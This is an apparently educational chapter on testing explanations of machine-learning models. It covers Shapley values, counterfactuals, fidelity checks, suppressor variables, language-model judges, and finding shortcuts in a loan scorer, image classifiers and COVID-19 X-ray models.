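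They worry that an auditor could wrongly accuse a model of using a forbidden input. That is fair if the auditor asks which inputs the model uses. The conditional result could still interest someone asking whether scores track income through postcode. The bank's requirement is about what pushed the score up, so it should specify the marginal method or a fixed reference, and name the reference. Asking for "SHAP values" is too ambiguous, because Lundberg and Lee define them by the conditional method but often compute them as if inputs were independent, which amounts to the marginal method.

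### Counterfactuals and prototypes

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. This is more useful to an applicant who has been refused than a statement such as "debt added 15 points". To produce one, the tester sets the target outcome, decides which inputs may change and how to measure the size of a change, then runs a program to find the nearest case that meets the target.

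Suppose the bank lends to anyone with a score of 45 or less. Swapping in only the reference income lowers the applicant's score to 60, and swapping in only the reference debt lowers it to 50, neither of which is enough. Swapping in only the reference postcode lowers it to 40. So the simplest counterfactual is "you would have got the loan if you lived somewhere else". This is poor advice for the applicant but useful to a tester, because it shows that the postcode alone can change the decision. If the search can't change the postcode, the applicant needs both the higher income and the lower debt. A finer search would try values between the applicant's and the reference values, and might find a smaller change to each.

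Most loan refusals have several counterfactuals, and the bank's choice of which to show depends partly on how it wants to look. A counterfactual also describes only how the current model behaves. Paying off a debt may lower an applicant's risk score without making them more likely to repay the loan, and after the model is next retrained, paying off that debt may no longer lower the score enough for approval.

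Prototypes are past cases used to explain the model's output on a new one. The software stores the model's internal representation of each past case and shows the user the cases whose representations are closest to that of the new case. An analyst might see that the truck in today's photograph is closest to four trucks from the training set. This is easy to understand, but the analyst still has to guess what the pictures have in common for the model. If all five show a dirt road, the model could be matching the road. Some developers reduce the guesswork by building networks that decide by comparing parts of an image with stored examples, so that the examples are part of the computation. In lending, prototypes also raise a privacy problem, because each one is a real person's loan file.

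### The dispute over readable models

The loan scores above follow a short rule. The score starts at 20 and rises by 10 for low income, 10 for high debt and 20 for the postcode, plus another 10 if the high debt and the postcode occur together. The Shapley values don't show this interaction, because they split its 10 points equally between debt and postcode. A model that added 10 for income, 15 for debt and 25 for the postcode, with no interaction, would have the same Shapley values for this applicant but would score some other applicants differently. A reader who has the rule itself therefore doesn't need the chart of Shapley values.

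Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024), in *Explainable AI Policy*, want policymakers to take this much further. They argue that a post hoc explanation only estimates what the model does, which leaves room for error and hidden bias. In policing, finance and health care, they think it should be "a course of last resort" if regulators tolerate it at all. They also reject the assumption that a readable model must be less accurate, drawing on a widely cited 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. They have a stake in the argument because they run a company with its own alternative to post hoc methods.

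Defenders of post hoc methods mostly argue from accuracy. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern data sets. If a complex model catches more loan defaults or tumours than a readable one, requiring the readable one also harms people. Whether complex models are more accurate is a factual question, and the answer probably depends on the data, since readable models suit small tables much better than photographs.

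Some post hoc explanations are exact facts about the model, so it is also too broad to call them all guesses. The eight loan scores are exact, and so is a counterfactual that the tester has run. When these mislead, it is usually because a summary leaves something out or a reader misunderstands the comparison. LIME's explanations are guesses, because LIME replaces the model with a straight line. Testers can also measure, at least in part, how faithful an explanation is to the model.

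Witzel and colleagues' proposal is less convincing than their criticism. They suggest identifying the most important inputs before building the model, after which developers could use any algorithm and still have a fully interpretable result. But people can know a model's inputs without knowing how the model combines them. The bank knew its three inputs and still had to run the model eight times to find out that debt and postcode reinforce each other.

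For high-stakes decisions, the supplier of a complex model should have to justify using it. The bank can ask for the best readable model trained on the same data and compare the two on the cost of wrong decisions. If the complex model's errors cost $150,000 per 1,000 applications and the readable model's cost $152,000, the complex model saves $2 per application. That saving has to cover the cost of producing explanations, checking them, and rechecking them after every retraining. With three inputs, the bank should expect to choose the card. The drone program has no readable alternative, so it needs a way to check its post hoc explanations.

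### The tools

Few testers write their own code for these methods. The best-known package for Shapley values is the open-source shap, and scikit-learn is enough for permutation importance. Captum offers gradient methods for networks built with PyTorch, a common programming library. The defaults in such packages determine choices such as the reference unless the tester overrides them, so a test report should record the package, its version and its settings.

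The US Defense Department has its own suite, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), run by its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) lists eleven tools from outside developers, for jobs such as attacking models, finding mislabelled data and writing reports. Only XAITK, from the software company Kitware, produces explanations. JATIC tests models rather than whole systems. It began with models that classify images or locate objects in them, so it would suit the truck detector but be of little use to the bank.

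XAITK grew out of an explainable AI program at DARPA, the department's research agency. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024), the company then received $2.2 million for another year of work on XAITK and a companion toolkit, NRTK, which simulates realistic disturbances to images. One aim was to combine the two, using heatmaps to explain why a model fails on a disturbed image.

JATIC was still running in mid-2026. CDAO's *Analytic Tools* page lists it as a current program and includes explainability among the qualities it tests. Kitware's *Release Notes* for the XAITK saliency package still show version numbers below 1.0, which by convention means that updates may break a tester's scripts. NRTK is further along, and the notes for its *v1.0.4* release state that it meets the first maturity level of JATIC's program standards. That release mostly fixed documentation, packaging and software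 tests, so the level seems to concern the quality of the software more than the validity of its results.

The office behind JATIC used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense but now sits under the department's chief technology officer. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that some analysts warned this could sideline the office's work, but Andrew Mapes, its acting principal deputy, said the change lets the office move faster.

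A tester might get more from a JATIC tool that checks the data than from an explanation method. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* describes a part of the DataEval package that searches a data set for correlations a model could learn as shortcuts. If the photographs carry labels for the background, it could flag, before anyone trains a model on them, that military trucks mostly appear on dirt roads.

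## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

The bank could confirm its three Shapley values (income 10, debt 15, postcode 25) because it ran the model on all eight mixtures of two people. That isn't practical with dozens of inputs, so a tester has to check the numbers indirectly. Judging whether the chart makes sense is a poor check. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a person who sees an odd explanation can't tell whether the explanation or the model is wrong.

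Testers start with the checks that take the fewest resources, because an explanation that fails one may not be worth testing further. Each check can expose a particular kind of false explanation, but none can prove that an explanation is true.

### Repeatability and stability

The first check is to run the method twice on the same case, because methods that use random sampling can give different results each time. If the two runs rank the inputs differently, the ranking is partly due to chance. Suppose the values for debt and income average 15 and 10, and each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, about one run in eight will rank income above debt. Taking four times as many samples would halve the standard deviation and reduce the wrong rankings to about one run in a hundred.

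Suppliers can also make the numbers repeat exactly by fixing the random seed, the value that determines the software's random choices. This hides the noise without reducing it, so the tester should change the seed between runs.

Next the tester changes the input slightly. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) describes the principle that if a small change leaves the model's response nearly the same, the explanation should stay nearly the same too. For example, the bank could add $50 to the applicant's debt. If the score stays at 70 but the contribution of postcode drops from 25 to 12, two almost identical applicants would get different reasons. For heatmaps, a common measure is the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights. It is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no overlap.

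A stability test checks whether similar inputs get similar explanations. A failure is hard to interpret. The explanation method may be erratic, or the model may be brittle and really rely on different things for the two inputs, in which case an accurate explanation has to change. The tester should investigate both possibilities. Passing is also weak evidence that an explanation is accurate, since an overlay that always highlights the middle of the picture would pass.

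### Scrambling the weights

For the third check, the tester replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and produces the explanation again. A truck detector with random weights has lost everything it learned about trucks, so an overlay showing what it relied on should look different. If the overlay still highlights the cab and the cargo bed, it depends almost entirely on the photograph rather than on what the model learned, and the tester should reject it. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check in 2018. Nauta and colleagues cite the Adebayo team's finding that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines.

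Nauta and colleagues recommend scrambling the model's weights several times, in case one scrambled model happens to give an explanation similar to the original. They also stress that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. A changed overlay shows only that the weights affect it somehow, so a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would pass.

The check requires permission to alter the weights. A bank without that permission could have the supplier run the check while the bank's testers watch. In a related check, the developer shuffles the right answers in a copy of the training data, trains a second model on it and compares the two models' explanations. If they match, the explanations don't depend on what the model learned about the link between inputs and answers.

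### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes inputs in the explanation's order of importance and records the model's output after each removal. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. "Removing" an input from the loan model means replacing its value with the reference applicant's. The bank's chart ranks postcode first, then debt, then income, and removing them in that order lowers the score from 70 to 40, then 30, then 20.

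To summarise the curve in one number, the tester averages each pair of neighbouring scores, which gives 55, 35 and 25, and then averages those results to get a mean height of 38.3. The reverse order gives scores of 70, 60, 40 and 20, with a mean height of 48.3. Lower is better, so the chart's ranking passes with the smaller mean.

An insertion test starts from the reference applicant and adds the real applicant's values in the same order. The score should rise quickly, so a higher mean is better.

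| Order | Scores in deletion | Mean height | Scores in insertion | Mean height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode, debt, income | 70, 40, 30, 20 | 38.3 | 20, 40, 60, 70 | 48.3 |
| Postcode, income, debt | 70, 40, 30, 20 | 38.3 | 20, 40, 50, 70 | 45.0 |
| Income, debt, postcode | 70, 60, 40, 20 | 48.3 | 20, 30, 40, 70 | 38.3 |

Deletion alone can't distinguish the first two rankings. Once the postcode is removed, debt and income matter equally, because debt adds its extra 10 points only when the postcode is present. Insertion shows the difference, which is a good reason to run both tests.

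If the explanation fails this test, inputs near the bottom of its ranking move the score more than inputs near the top. With dozens of inputs, there are too many orders to try, so the tester should compare the explanation's ranking with a few hundred random ones. Both tests check only the order, so a chart that showed 45 points for postcode, 3 for debt and 2 for income would also pass. To check the sizes, the tester removes one input at a time and compares each drop in the score with that input's attribution. For this applicant, removing postcode, debt and income separately lowers the score by 30, 20 and 10 points. Their attributions are 25, 15 and 10, which gives a correlation of 0.98.

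Deletion can mislead in the same way as the marginal method for Shapley values, which *ExplainerPFN* (2026) says uses combinations of inputs "that never arise in practice". If the loan model also used monthly repayments, replacing the debt but keeping the repayments would produce an applicant who owes $5,000 and pays $900 a month. A large drop in the score would then be weak evidence of how the model treats real applicants. The same problem arises when a tester covers part of a photograph with a grey square. The detector had no grey squares in its training data, so the square itself may lower its output.

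Overlapping inputs can make an accurate attribution look false. If debt and repayments carry the same information, the model may need only one of them, so removing debt barely changes the score even if the model was using it.

Some researchers retrain the model after each removal so that it has learned from inputs like the altered ones, but this means they test a different model. A precaution that takes less computation is to repeat the test with several kinds of replacement, such as a blurred patch and a patch from another photograph. If the explanation passes with only one of them, the result reflects the choice of replacement more than the model. An attribution that compares the applicant with a stated reference should also face at least one test that uses the same reference. Otherwise it can fail only because the test made a different comparison.

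### Planting a known answer

The most informative check is to build a case where the tester knows what the model relies on. With tabular data, the tester can write the model by hand. Given the loan rule from the previous section, Shapley software must return 10, 15 and 25 for the applicant. If it doesn't, the code or the settings contain a mistake.

For the truck detector, testers could add a small yellow square to one corner of every military photograph in a copy of the training set and train a model on that copy. Before testing the explanation, they have to confirm that the model learned to use the square, which they can do by adding it to photographs of civilian trucks and seeing whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the overlay should highlight the square, and a method that misses it can't be trusted to find that kind of shortcut in that kind of model. If the answer doesn't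 change, an overlay that leaves the square dark is correct.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes experiments by Guidotti in which the right explanation was known. Methods that explain a decision with rules missed some inputs as the number of inputs grew, and methods that score inputs overlooked relevant ones and gave others the wrong weight.

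Passing this test validates an explanation method only for features like the planted one. A yellow square is much easier to highlight than the texture of a dirt road, so testers should also plant a subtle feature.

Some evaluations score an explanation by comparing it with the areas of a picture that people have marked as the correct answer. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that this tends to measure plausibility rather than whether the explanation is true of the model, because the model may not rely on the areas people would. For example, if a model relies on the road and people marked something else, an accurate explanation would get a low score.

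### Inputs unrelated to the target

An explanation can pass all these checks and still lead a tester to the wrong conclusion. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that popular methods systematically give weight to inputs that are statistically unrelated to the target, which is the thing the model is meant to predict. In their simplest example, the target is $Y$, and $X_2$ is a quantity that has nothing to do with it. The other input is a measurement that mixes the two:

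$$X_1 = Y - X_2$$

The best model adds the inputs, because $X_1 + X_2 = Y$. $X_2$ alone is useless for predicting $Y$, but it has the same weight as $X_1$.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a version with the opposite sign, which works like weighing a dog on a bathroom scale. The owner steps on the scale with the dog, reads 78 kilograms, and subtracts her own 70. Her weight is unrelated to the dog's, but the answer depends on it as much as on the reading. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable because the model uses it to suppress irrelevant variation in another input.

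Haufe and colleagues list gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP, permutation importance and counterfactuals among the affected methods, based partly on the mathematics in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). Deletion tests don't expose the problem, because replacing the owner's weight with an average one makes the answer wrong, so the test confirms that her weight is important. Readable models have the same problem, since a person can read the formula "scale minus owner" and still misunderstand why the owner is in it.

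An explanation can highlight a feature that the model uses only to correct for another, which could easily mislead someone looking for shortcuts. A truck detector might use the brightness of the sky to correct for shadows on the vehicle. The overlay would highlight the sky, and the tester might report that the model identifies military trucks by the weather. Editing the sky wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the model's output could change whether it uses the sky as a shortcut or to correct for shadows. The tester would have to check whether military and civilian trucks in the data were photographed under different skies. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a similar mistake in medicine. A model adjusts a blood marker by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex, and a clinician who learns that sex influenced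 the result wrongly concludes that sex is linked to the disease.

One reply is that the methods correctly describe the model rather than the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that an explanation can describe the model's behaviour or the structure of the data, and that the right choice depends on the use. Their paper predates the latest suppressor papers, but the argument applies to those too. The model does use $X_2$, and an owner who enters the wrong body weight will get the wrong dog weight. *Scrutinizing XAI* itself counts the suppressor as an input that influences the model, but not as one related to the target.

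Haufe and colleagues answer that describing the model's formula is not enough for what people want to do with explanations, such as find faults or decide what to change in the world. In their example, whenever $X_2$ rises by one, $X_1$ falls by one and the output stays the same. Saying that the model bases its decisions on $X_2$ is therefore misleading, even though $X_2$ is in the formula.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) traces the effect to the way the inputs cause one another. The dog's weight and the owner's together determine the scale reading, so once the reading is known, the owner's weight gives information about the dog's. The paper concludes that measures of importance need causal context, meaning knowledge of which quantities influence which, but few testers have this knowledge in full for their data.

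The first reply is convincing for the bank's narrow question about what pushed a score up, and a suppressor belongs in that answer. It is much less convincing for a tester who wants to know whether the model is right for the right reasons. That tester can at least check whether each input with a high attribution is related to the outcome on its own, and report the result beside the attribution. A high-attribution input with no such relation may be a suppressor, or it may matter only in combination with other inputs, so someone who knows the data still has to look at it.

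### When methods disagree

Different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same output, but this doesn't always mean that one of them is wrong. For example, the gradient for an applicant's debt can be about zero when the Shapley value is large. Both are accurate, because the gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in debt, while the Shapley value measures how much the applicant's debt contributed to the output compared with a baseline.

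Methods built for the same question can disagree too. Stefanowski reports that even very similar methods produce significantly different counterfactuals, so two refused applicants in the same position could get different advice. To deal with this, Stefanowski and colleagues tried running several methods and discarding any counterfactual that another one equals or beats on every criterion, such as how few inputs it changes and how realistic it is. A person or a fixed rule then chooses from the short list that remains.

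Different measures of fidelity also rank the same methods differently, according to findings cited by Haufe and colleagues, so a developer can choose the measure that favours its own method. A company that has to justify a decision could similarly choose the method with the most convenient explanation. With five methods and five measures, a supplier has 25 combinations and will probably report only one. The bank can prevent this by naming the method, the reference and the fidelity measures in the contract before anyone has seen a result.

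Agreement between explanation methods is reasonable confirmation when the methods work very differently. LIME and Kernel SHAP, however, both fit a linear formula to altered copies of the input, so they can share an error. Also, if a model finds a dog's weight by subtracting its owner's weight from their combined weight, most methods would agree that the owner's weight is important, even though it doesn't predict the dog's weight on its own.

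### A scorecard for medical images

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) turns several of these checks into a framework for medical devices. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration and offer the framework to start a discussion. They judge an explanation on consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order. Consistency means that the explanation stays stable when the image changes slightly. Nauta and colleagues use the same word for repeatability, so a tester should find out which one a supplier means. In the framework, plausibility is measured by how well the explanation matches what is important according to experts or known facts, and usefulness includes faster decisions as well as better ones.

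The results go on a scorecard with two parts. The descriptive part covers the method and software, the intended users and task, known limitations and failure cases, and how the developers validated the explanation. The quantitative part reports the measurements. A buyer could use the descriptive part almost unchanged for a loan model.

In a worked example, Lago and colleagues trained a network to find lesions in synthetic breast X-rays for which they knew each lesion's exact location. They compared two kinds of heatmap, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM, on 150 images, half of which contained a lesion. Eigen CAM highlights the strongest overall patterns in the network's internal activity. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and records how much the output changes.

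The heatmaps varied noticeably with the radiation dose and the rotation of the image, even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM matched the lesions much better than Eigen CAM did. It also did better on fidelity, which the team tested by scrambling layers of the network and by covering the most highlighted region. Covering Ablation CAM's region reduced the model's accuracy, but covering Eigen CAM's largely didn't, which suggests that the model hardly used that region.

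Some details of the case are questionable. One example of a rotation is 50 degrees, which is not a small change. In an image chosen to illustrate high fidelity, covering the most highlighted region changed the heatmap a lot but left the prediction the same. In a deletion test, that result would count against the explanation. The team didn't test usefulness, and the framework has no pass marks because the researchers think they have to be set and justified for each application.

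The order of the criteria is a bigger problem for testers, because explanations have to meet the plausibility criterion before they go to the trial with clinicians. Lago and colleagues give the example of a flawed model that separates sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of the image. An accurate heatmap would highlight that information and get a low plausibility score. The framework is meant for clinicians using a finished device, and an implausible heatmap may well be of little help to them. But a tester needs to see that heatmap, and should therefore check fidelity first and treat a faithful but implausible explanation as a sign of a possible fault in the model.

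### What researchers measure

Few developers of explanation methods have checked them this thoroughly. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked convincing, while 58 percent included some quantitative evaluation. Twenty-two percent included a study with people, but fewer than a quarter of those studies used experts in the relevant field.

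The review sorts the qualities of a good explanation into twelve properties, called Co-12 because each name begins with "co". It calls fidelity "correctness" and plausibility "coherence". Other properties include "compactness" (the explanation's size) and "contrastivity" (whether explanations of different outcomes differ). Of the 181 papers with quantitative results, 73 measured just one property, often coherence. Researchers were therefore measuring plausibility at least as readily as fidelity. Practice improved over the years the review covers and may have improved further since.

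Dembinsky and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2025 and found a different problem, too many measures. Their framework, VXAI, sorts the measures proposed in 362 papers into 41 groups, 18 of which address fidelity directly. Guided deletion and related measures account for 75 papers, and weight scrambling accounts for five. Because the review counted only papers that proposed a measure or a variant of one, those 75 papers contain roughly 75 versions of the same idea.

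Few of these measures have a threshold that separates a good explanation from a bad one, so a supplier who reports "a faithfulness score of 0.81" has told the bank almost nothing. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several complementary measures and comparing the explanation with random or deliberately simple ones. If random attributions score 0.79 on the same measure, 0.81 is unimpressive. They also warn that when a method optimises a measure while producing the explanation, as many counterfactual methods do, a good score on that measure is not independent evidence.

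### Language models as judges

In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) propose having a language model rate explanations as a cheaper way to compare them. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 explanations from five methods and told it to answer as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. It rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability (whether the explanation helps someone take the right next step) and faithfulness.

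To check GPT-5.4's ratings, 48 people rated some of the same explanations. The rank correlation between the average ratings from people and from the model was 0.693, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It was calculated from only 32 pairs of averages, from four text explanations of one case about whether a telephone customer would leave, each rated on eight qualities. Some of the agreement may come from differences between the qualities. If people and GPT-5.4 both give high marks for clarity and low marks for actionability, the correlation will be high even if they disagree about which explanation is best.

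The results for individual qualities vary widely. The correlation was 0.8 for faithfulness but minus 0.894 for actionability, where GPT-5.4 put the four explanations in nearly the opposite order to people. Neither number is reliable with only four explanations, and Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these patterns exploratory.

Agreement with people would not establish fidelity, because they couldn't see inside the model either, so a comparison with technical checks is more relevant. For SHAP and LIME explanations, the faithfulness ratings were practically unrelated to the results of a deletion test (correlation −0.127). The ratings correlated more strongly with measures of stability (0.66 to 0.75), but the researchers note that this may be partly because SHAP explanations were generally both more stable and more highly rated.

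One possible reason is that GPT-5.4 couldn't run the model. It received the explanation, a description of the task, the type of model and the name of the explanation method. The choice of method accounted for about 87 percent of the variation in its faithfulness ratings. GPT-5.4 may therefore have been rating the reputation of SHAP or LIME more than the particular explanation, though the study can't confirm this.

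Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues present the ratings as a way to screen many explanations before a study with people, not as a replacement for one. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, doubt that language models can stand in for users at all, because each setting where people use explanations is too specific. Screening for confusing wording seems a sensible use of the ratings.

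The bank could test such a judge by swapping the numbers for income and postcode in a correct chart. A judge given only the chart cannot detect that postcode should have 25 points and income 10. A language model with access to the loan model could detect the error by running the deletion test, and the bank could then rely on the test result instead of the rating.

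## Using explanations to find faults and choose test cases

Once an explanation method has passed some checks, a tester can use it to decide what to test next. A single explanation is rarely conclusive, since one heatmap that highlights a dirt road could be a fluke. Testers therefore collect explanations for many cases, group the similar ones and form a hypothesis about what the model relies on in each group. They then build and run test cases that could refute the hypothesis. If the fault is real, the developers repair it and the testers test again.

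### The loop at the bank

Suppose the bank has 10,000 recent applications. The tester computes Shapley values for all of them, which takes 80,000 model runs. The average contribution of postcode looks unremarkable, so the tester groups the applications by their pattern of contributions instead. In one group of 250, postcode adds at least 20 points, and a loan officer notices that all 250 applicants live on new housing estates. The supplier's postcode records are ten years old. The tester hypothesizes that the model treats any postcode missing from those records as high-risk.

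Swapping in the nearest older postcode should then lower these scores by 20 points or more, but that would also happen if people on the estates really defaulted more often. A better test is to give applicants from ordinary districts a postcode that doesn't exist. Nobody has defaulted there, so if their scores rise by 20 points, the missing record must be the cause. If the scores don't change, the hypothesis is wrong and the bank should look at the estates themselves.

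The fault changes the decision for only 50 of the 250 applicants with an estate postcode. The postcode alone raises the score from 20 to 40, which is still under the bank's cut-off of 45, so the other 200 get their loans. The 50 who are refused also have a low income or high debt, but each would score only 30 or 40 with an older postcode. These wrong refusals are 0.5 percent of all applications but 20 percent of the group.

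If a fault affects a share $p$ of cases, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen tests all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. The fault here affects 0.5 percent of all applications, so the chance that 300 tests drawn from all applications miss it is $0.995^{300}$, or about 22 percent. It affects 20 percent of the group, so the chance for 20 tests drawn from the group is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1 percent. A tester drawing from all applications would need roughly 890 tests to get the chance that low.

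This gain depends on the hypothesis being right, because 20 tests in a group without faults find nothing. A tester with 300 tests can hedge by spending 20 on the group and 280 at random. This lowers the chance of missing the fault to about 0.3 percent if the hypothesis is right, and raises it only from 22 to 25 percent if the hypothesis is wrong. The random tests are still worth running because they can find faults that nobody has a hypothesis about.

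All these figures assume that the tester can recognise a wrong refusal, but the bank has no repayment records for people it refused.

### Metamorphic testing

Testers who don't know the correct score can still use metamorphic testing, the Department of Defense guidebook's term for changing an input and checking for a known effect. In one version, the tester knows what kind of change to expect. For example, increasing someone's debt while keeping everything else equal should never lower the risk score. In the other version, the output should stay the same, such as when the tester replaces a postcode with another that has the same default rate.

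To run the swap test, the bank's staff list pairs of neighbouring postcodes with similar housing and default rates. The tester swaps the postcodes in 1,000 applications and flags every score that moves by more than 2 points and every decision that changes. An estate applicant whose score drops from 60 to 30 is easy to spot. Explanations help the tester choose which inputs to swap. This help hardly matters with three inputs, but with fifty there are too many possible swaps to try them all.

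The test depends on the expected relation being right. If people on one side of a road do default more often, the flagged scores may be correct. A useless model can also pass every swap test, for example by scoring every applicant at 20. A model that ignores postcode completely would pass too, but could still refuse most people from a poor district because their incomes are lower.

### Horses, source tags and blue sky

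Shortcuts are harder to catch than the fault in the bank example, because they produce correct answers on the test data. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report a well-known case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) They compared a neural network with an older kind of image classifier on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses very accurately.

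The team made heatmaps with a method that passes the model's output back step by step, dividing it at each step among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. The older classifier's maps often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a line of text crediting the photograph's source. Nobody had noticed that these source tags appeared mainly on horse pictures.

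The researchers tested the hypothesis in two experiments. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened considerably, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the team automated the grouping with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and clusters them by similarity. A person then looks at a few from each cluster. The older classifier's horse heatmaps fell into four clusters. One highlighted the horse and rider, two highlighted source tags (one in upright pictures, the other in wide ones), and one highlighted hurdles and other riding scenery.

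SpRAy then exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the edges of the others. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. This is good evidence that explanations can reveal a shortcut nobody suspects, but it is a single demonstration. The team had no list of every shortcut in the two models, so nobody can tell how many SpRAy missed.

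### Hospital marks on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models to find out what they had learned. The 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, and the 408 with it came from scientific publications and websites. A model could therefore take a shortcut and separate the two groups by any visible difference between the sources.

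The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Using simpler models did not help, nor did counting as positive only the Spanish images in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which differ in style between sources. So the researchers swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. The odds the model gave for COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much as the marker did, and only about four raised the negative image's odds as much. In another test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top of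 the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

The drop in performance on Spanish images, not the explanations, revealed that something was wrong with these models. Earlier research on pneumonia had also already found models using text on X-rays. The heatmaps helped identify what was wrong, and the experiments confirmed it.

The explanations also showed that the models relied on patients' positions, a shortcut that testing at new hospitals can miss. Positions differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish data too, so the shortcut kept working there. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, and that good results at another hospital are not enough to rule out shortcuts.

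Sometimes it is more direct to check the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each test whether a single property, such as sharpness, separates the positive images from the negative ones. Sharpness and contrast each did so in COVIDx, a popular data set assembled by computer scientists, but not in three sets curated by medical professionals. A heatmap would probably not help much in finding these shortcuts, because they are properties of the whole image rather than of a particular region.

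A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcut learning as a major reason.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

The main evidence against relying on explanations comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted three shortcuts (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in collections of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to other pictures produced the associated answer more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10 percent of the time.

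Heatmaps could reveal the tag when the researchers knew where to look. On tagged hand X-rays, the faulty model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means identical, and two unrelated pictures score close to 0. The sound model ignored the tag, but its maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A tester who trusted these maps would have reported a fault that the sound model didn't have. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

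The team also compared the two models' maps on pictures without a tag, to imitate a tester who doesn't know about the tag. For three of the four heatmap methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' scale, so the maps did differ. This is little help to a real tester, because they have only one model, with no sound version to compare it with, and a map of an untagged picture can't point to a tag.

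In the second part of the study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. Some saw heatmaps, some saw the training examples that most influenced an answer, and some saw no explanation. Others saw scores from a method called TCAV, which measures how strongly the output responds to a concept that the tester supplies, such as stripes. The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were:

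| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the faulty model, and only when given a warning. TCAV can test only for concepts somebody has already thought of. Even without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores gave the faulty model a 3 and the sound one a 4, while those without an explanation gave both a 4. The explanations made people hesitate, which would be enough reason to investigate the model but not enough to conclude that it was faulty. The participants couldn't investigate because their task was to judge the model, not to run experiments on it.

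This partly reconciles the study with the source tags. Lapuschkin's team looked at pictures that contained the shortcut, and then tested their suspicion by cutting and pasting. A tester should therefore collect explanations from the training data as well as from clean test images, and treat a highlighted feature as something to test rather than as a fault. (It could also be a suppressor variable, which the model uses only to correct for something else.)

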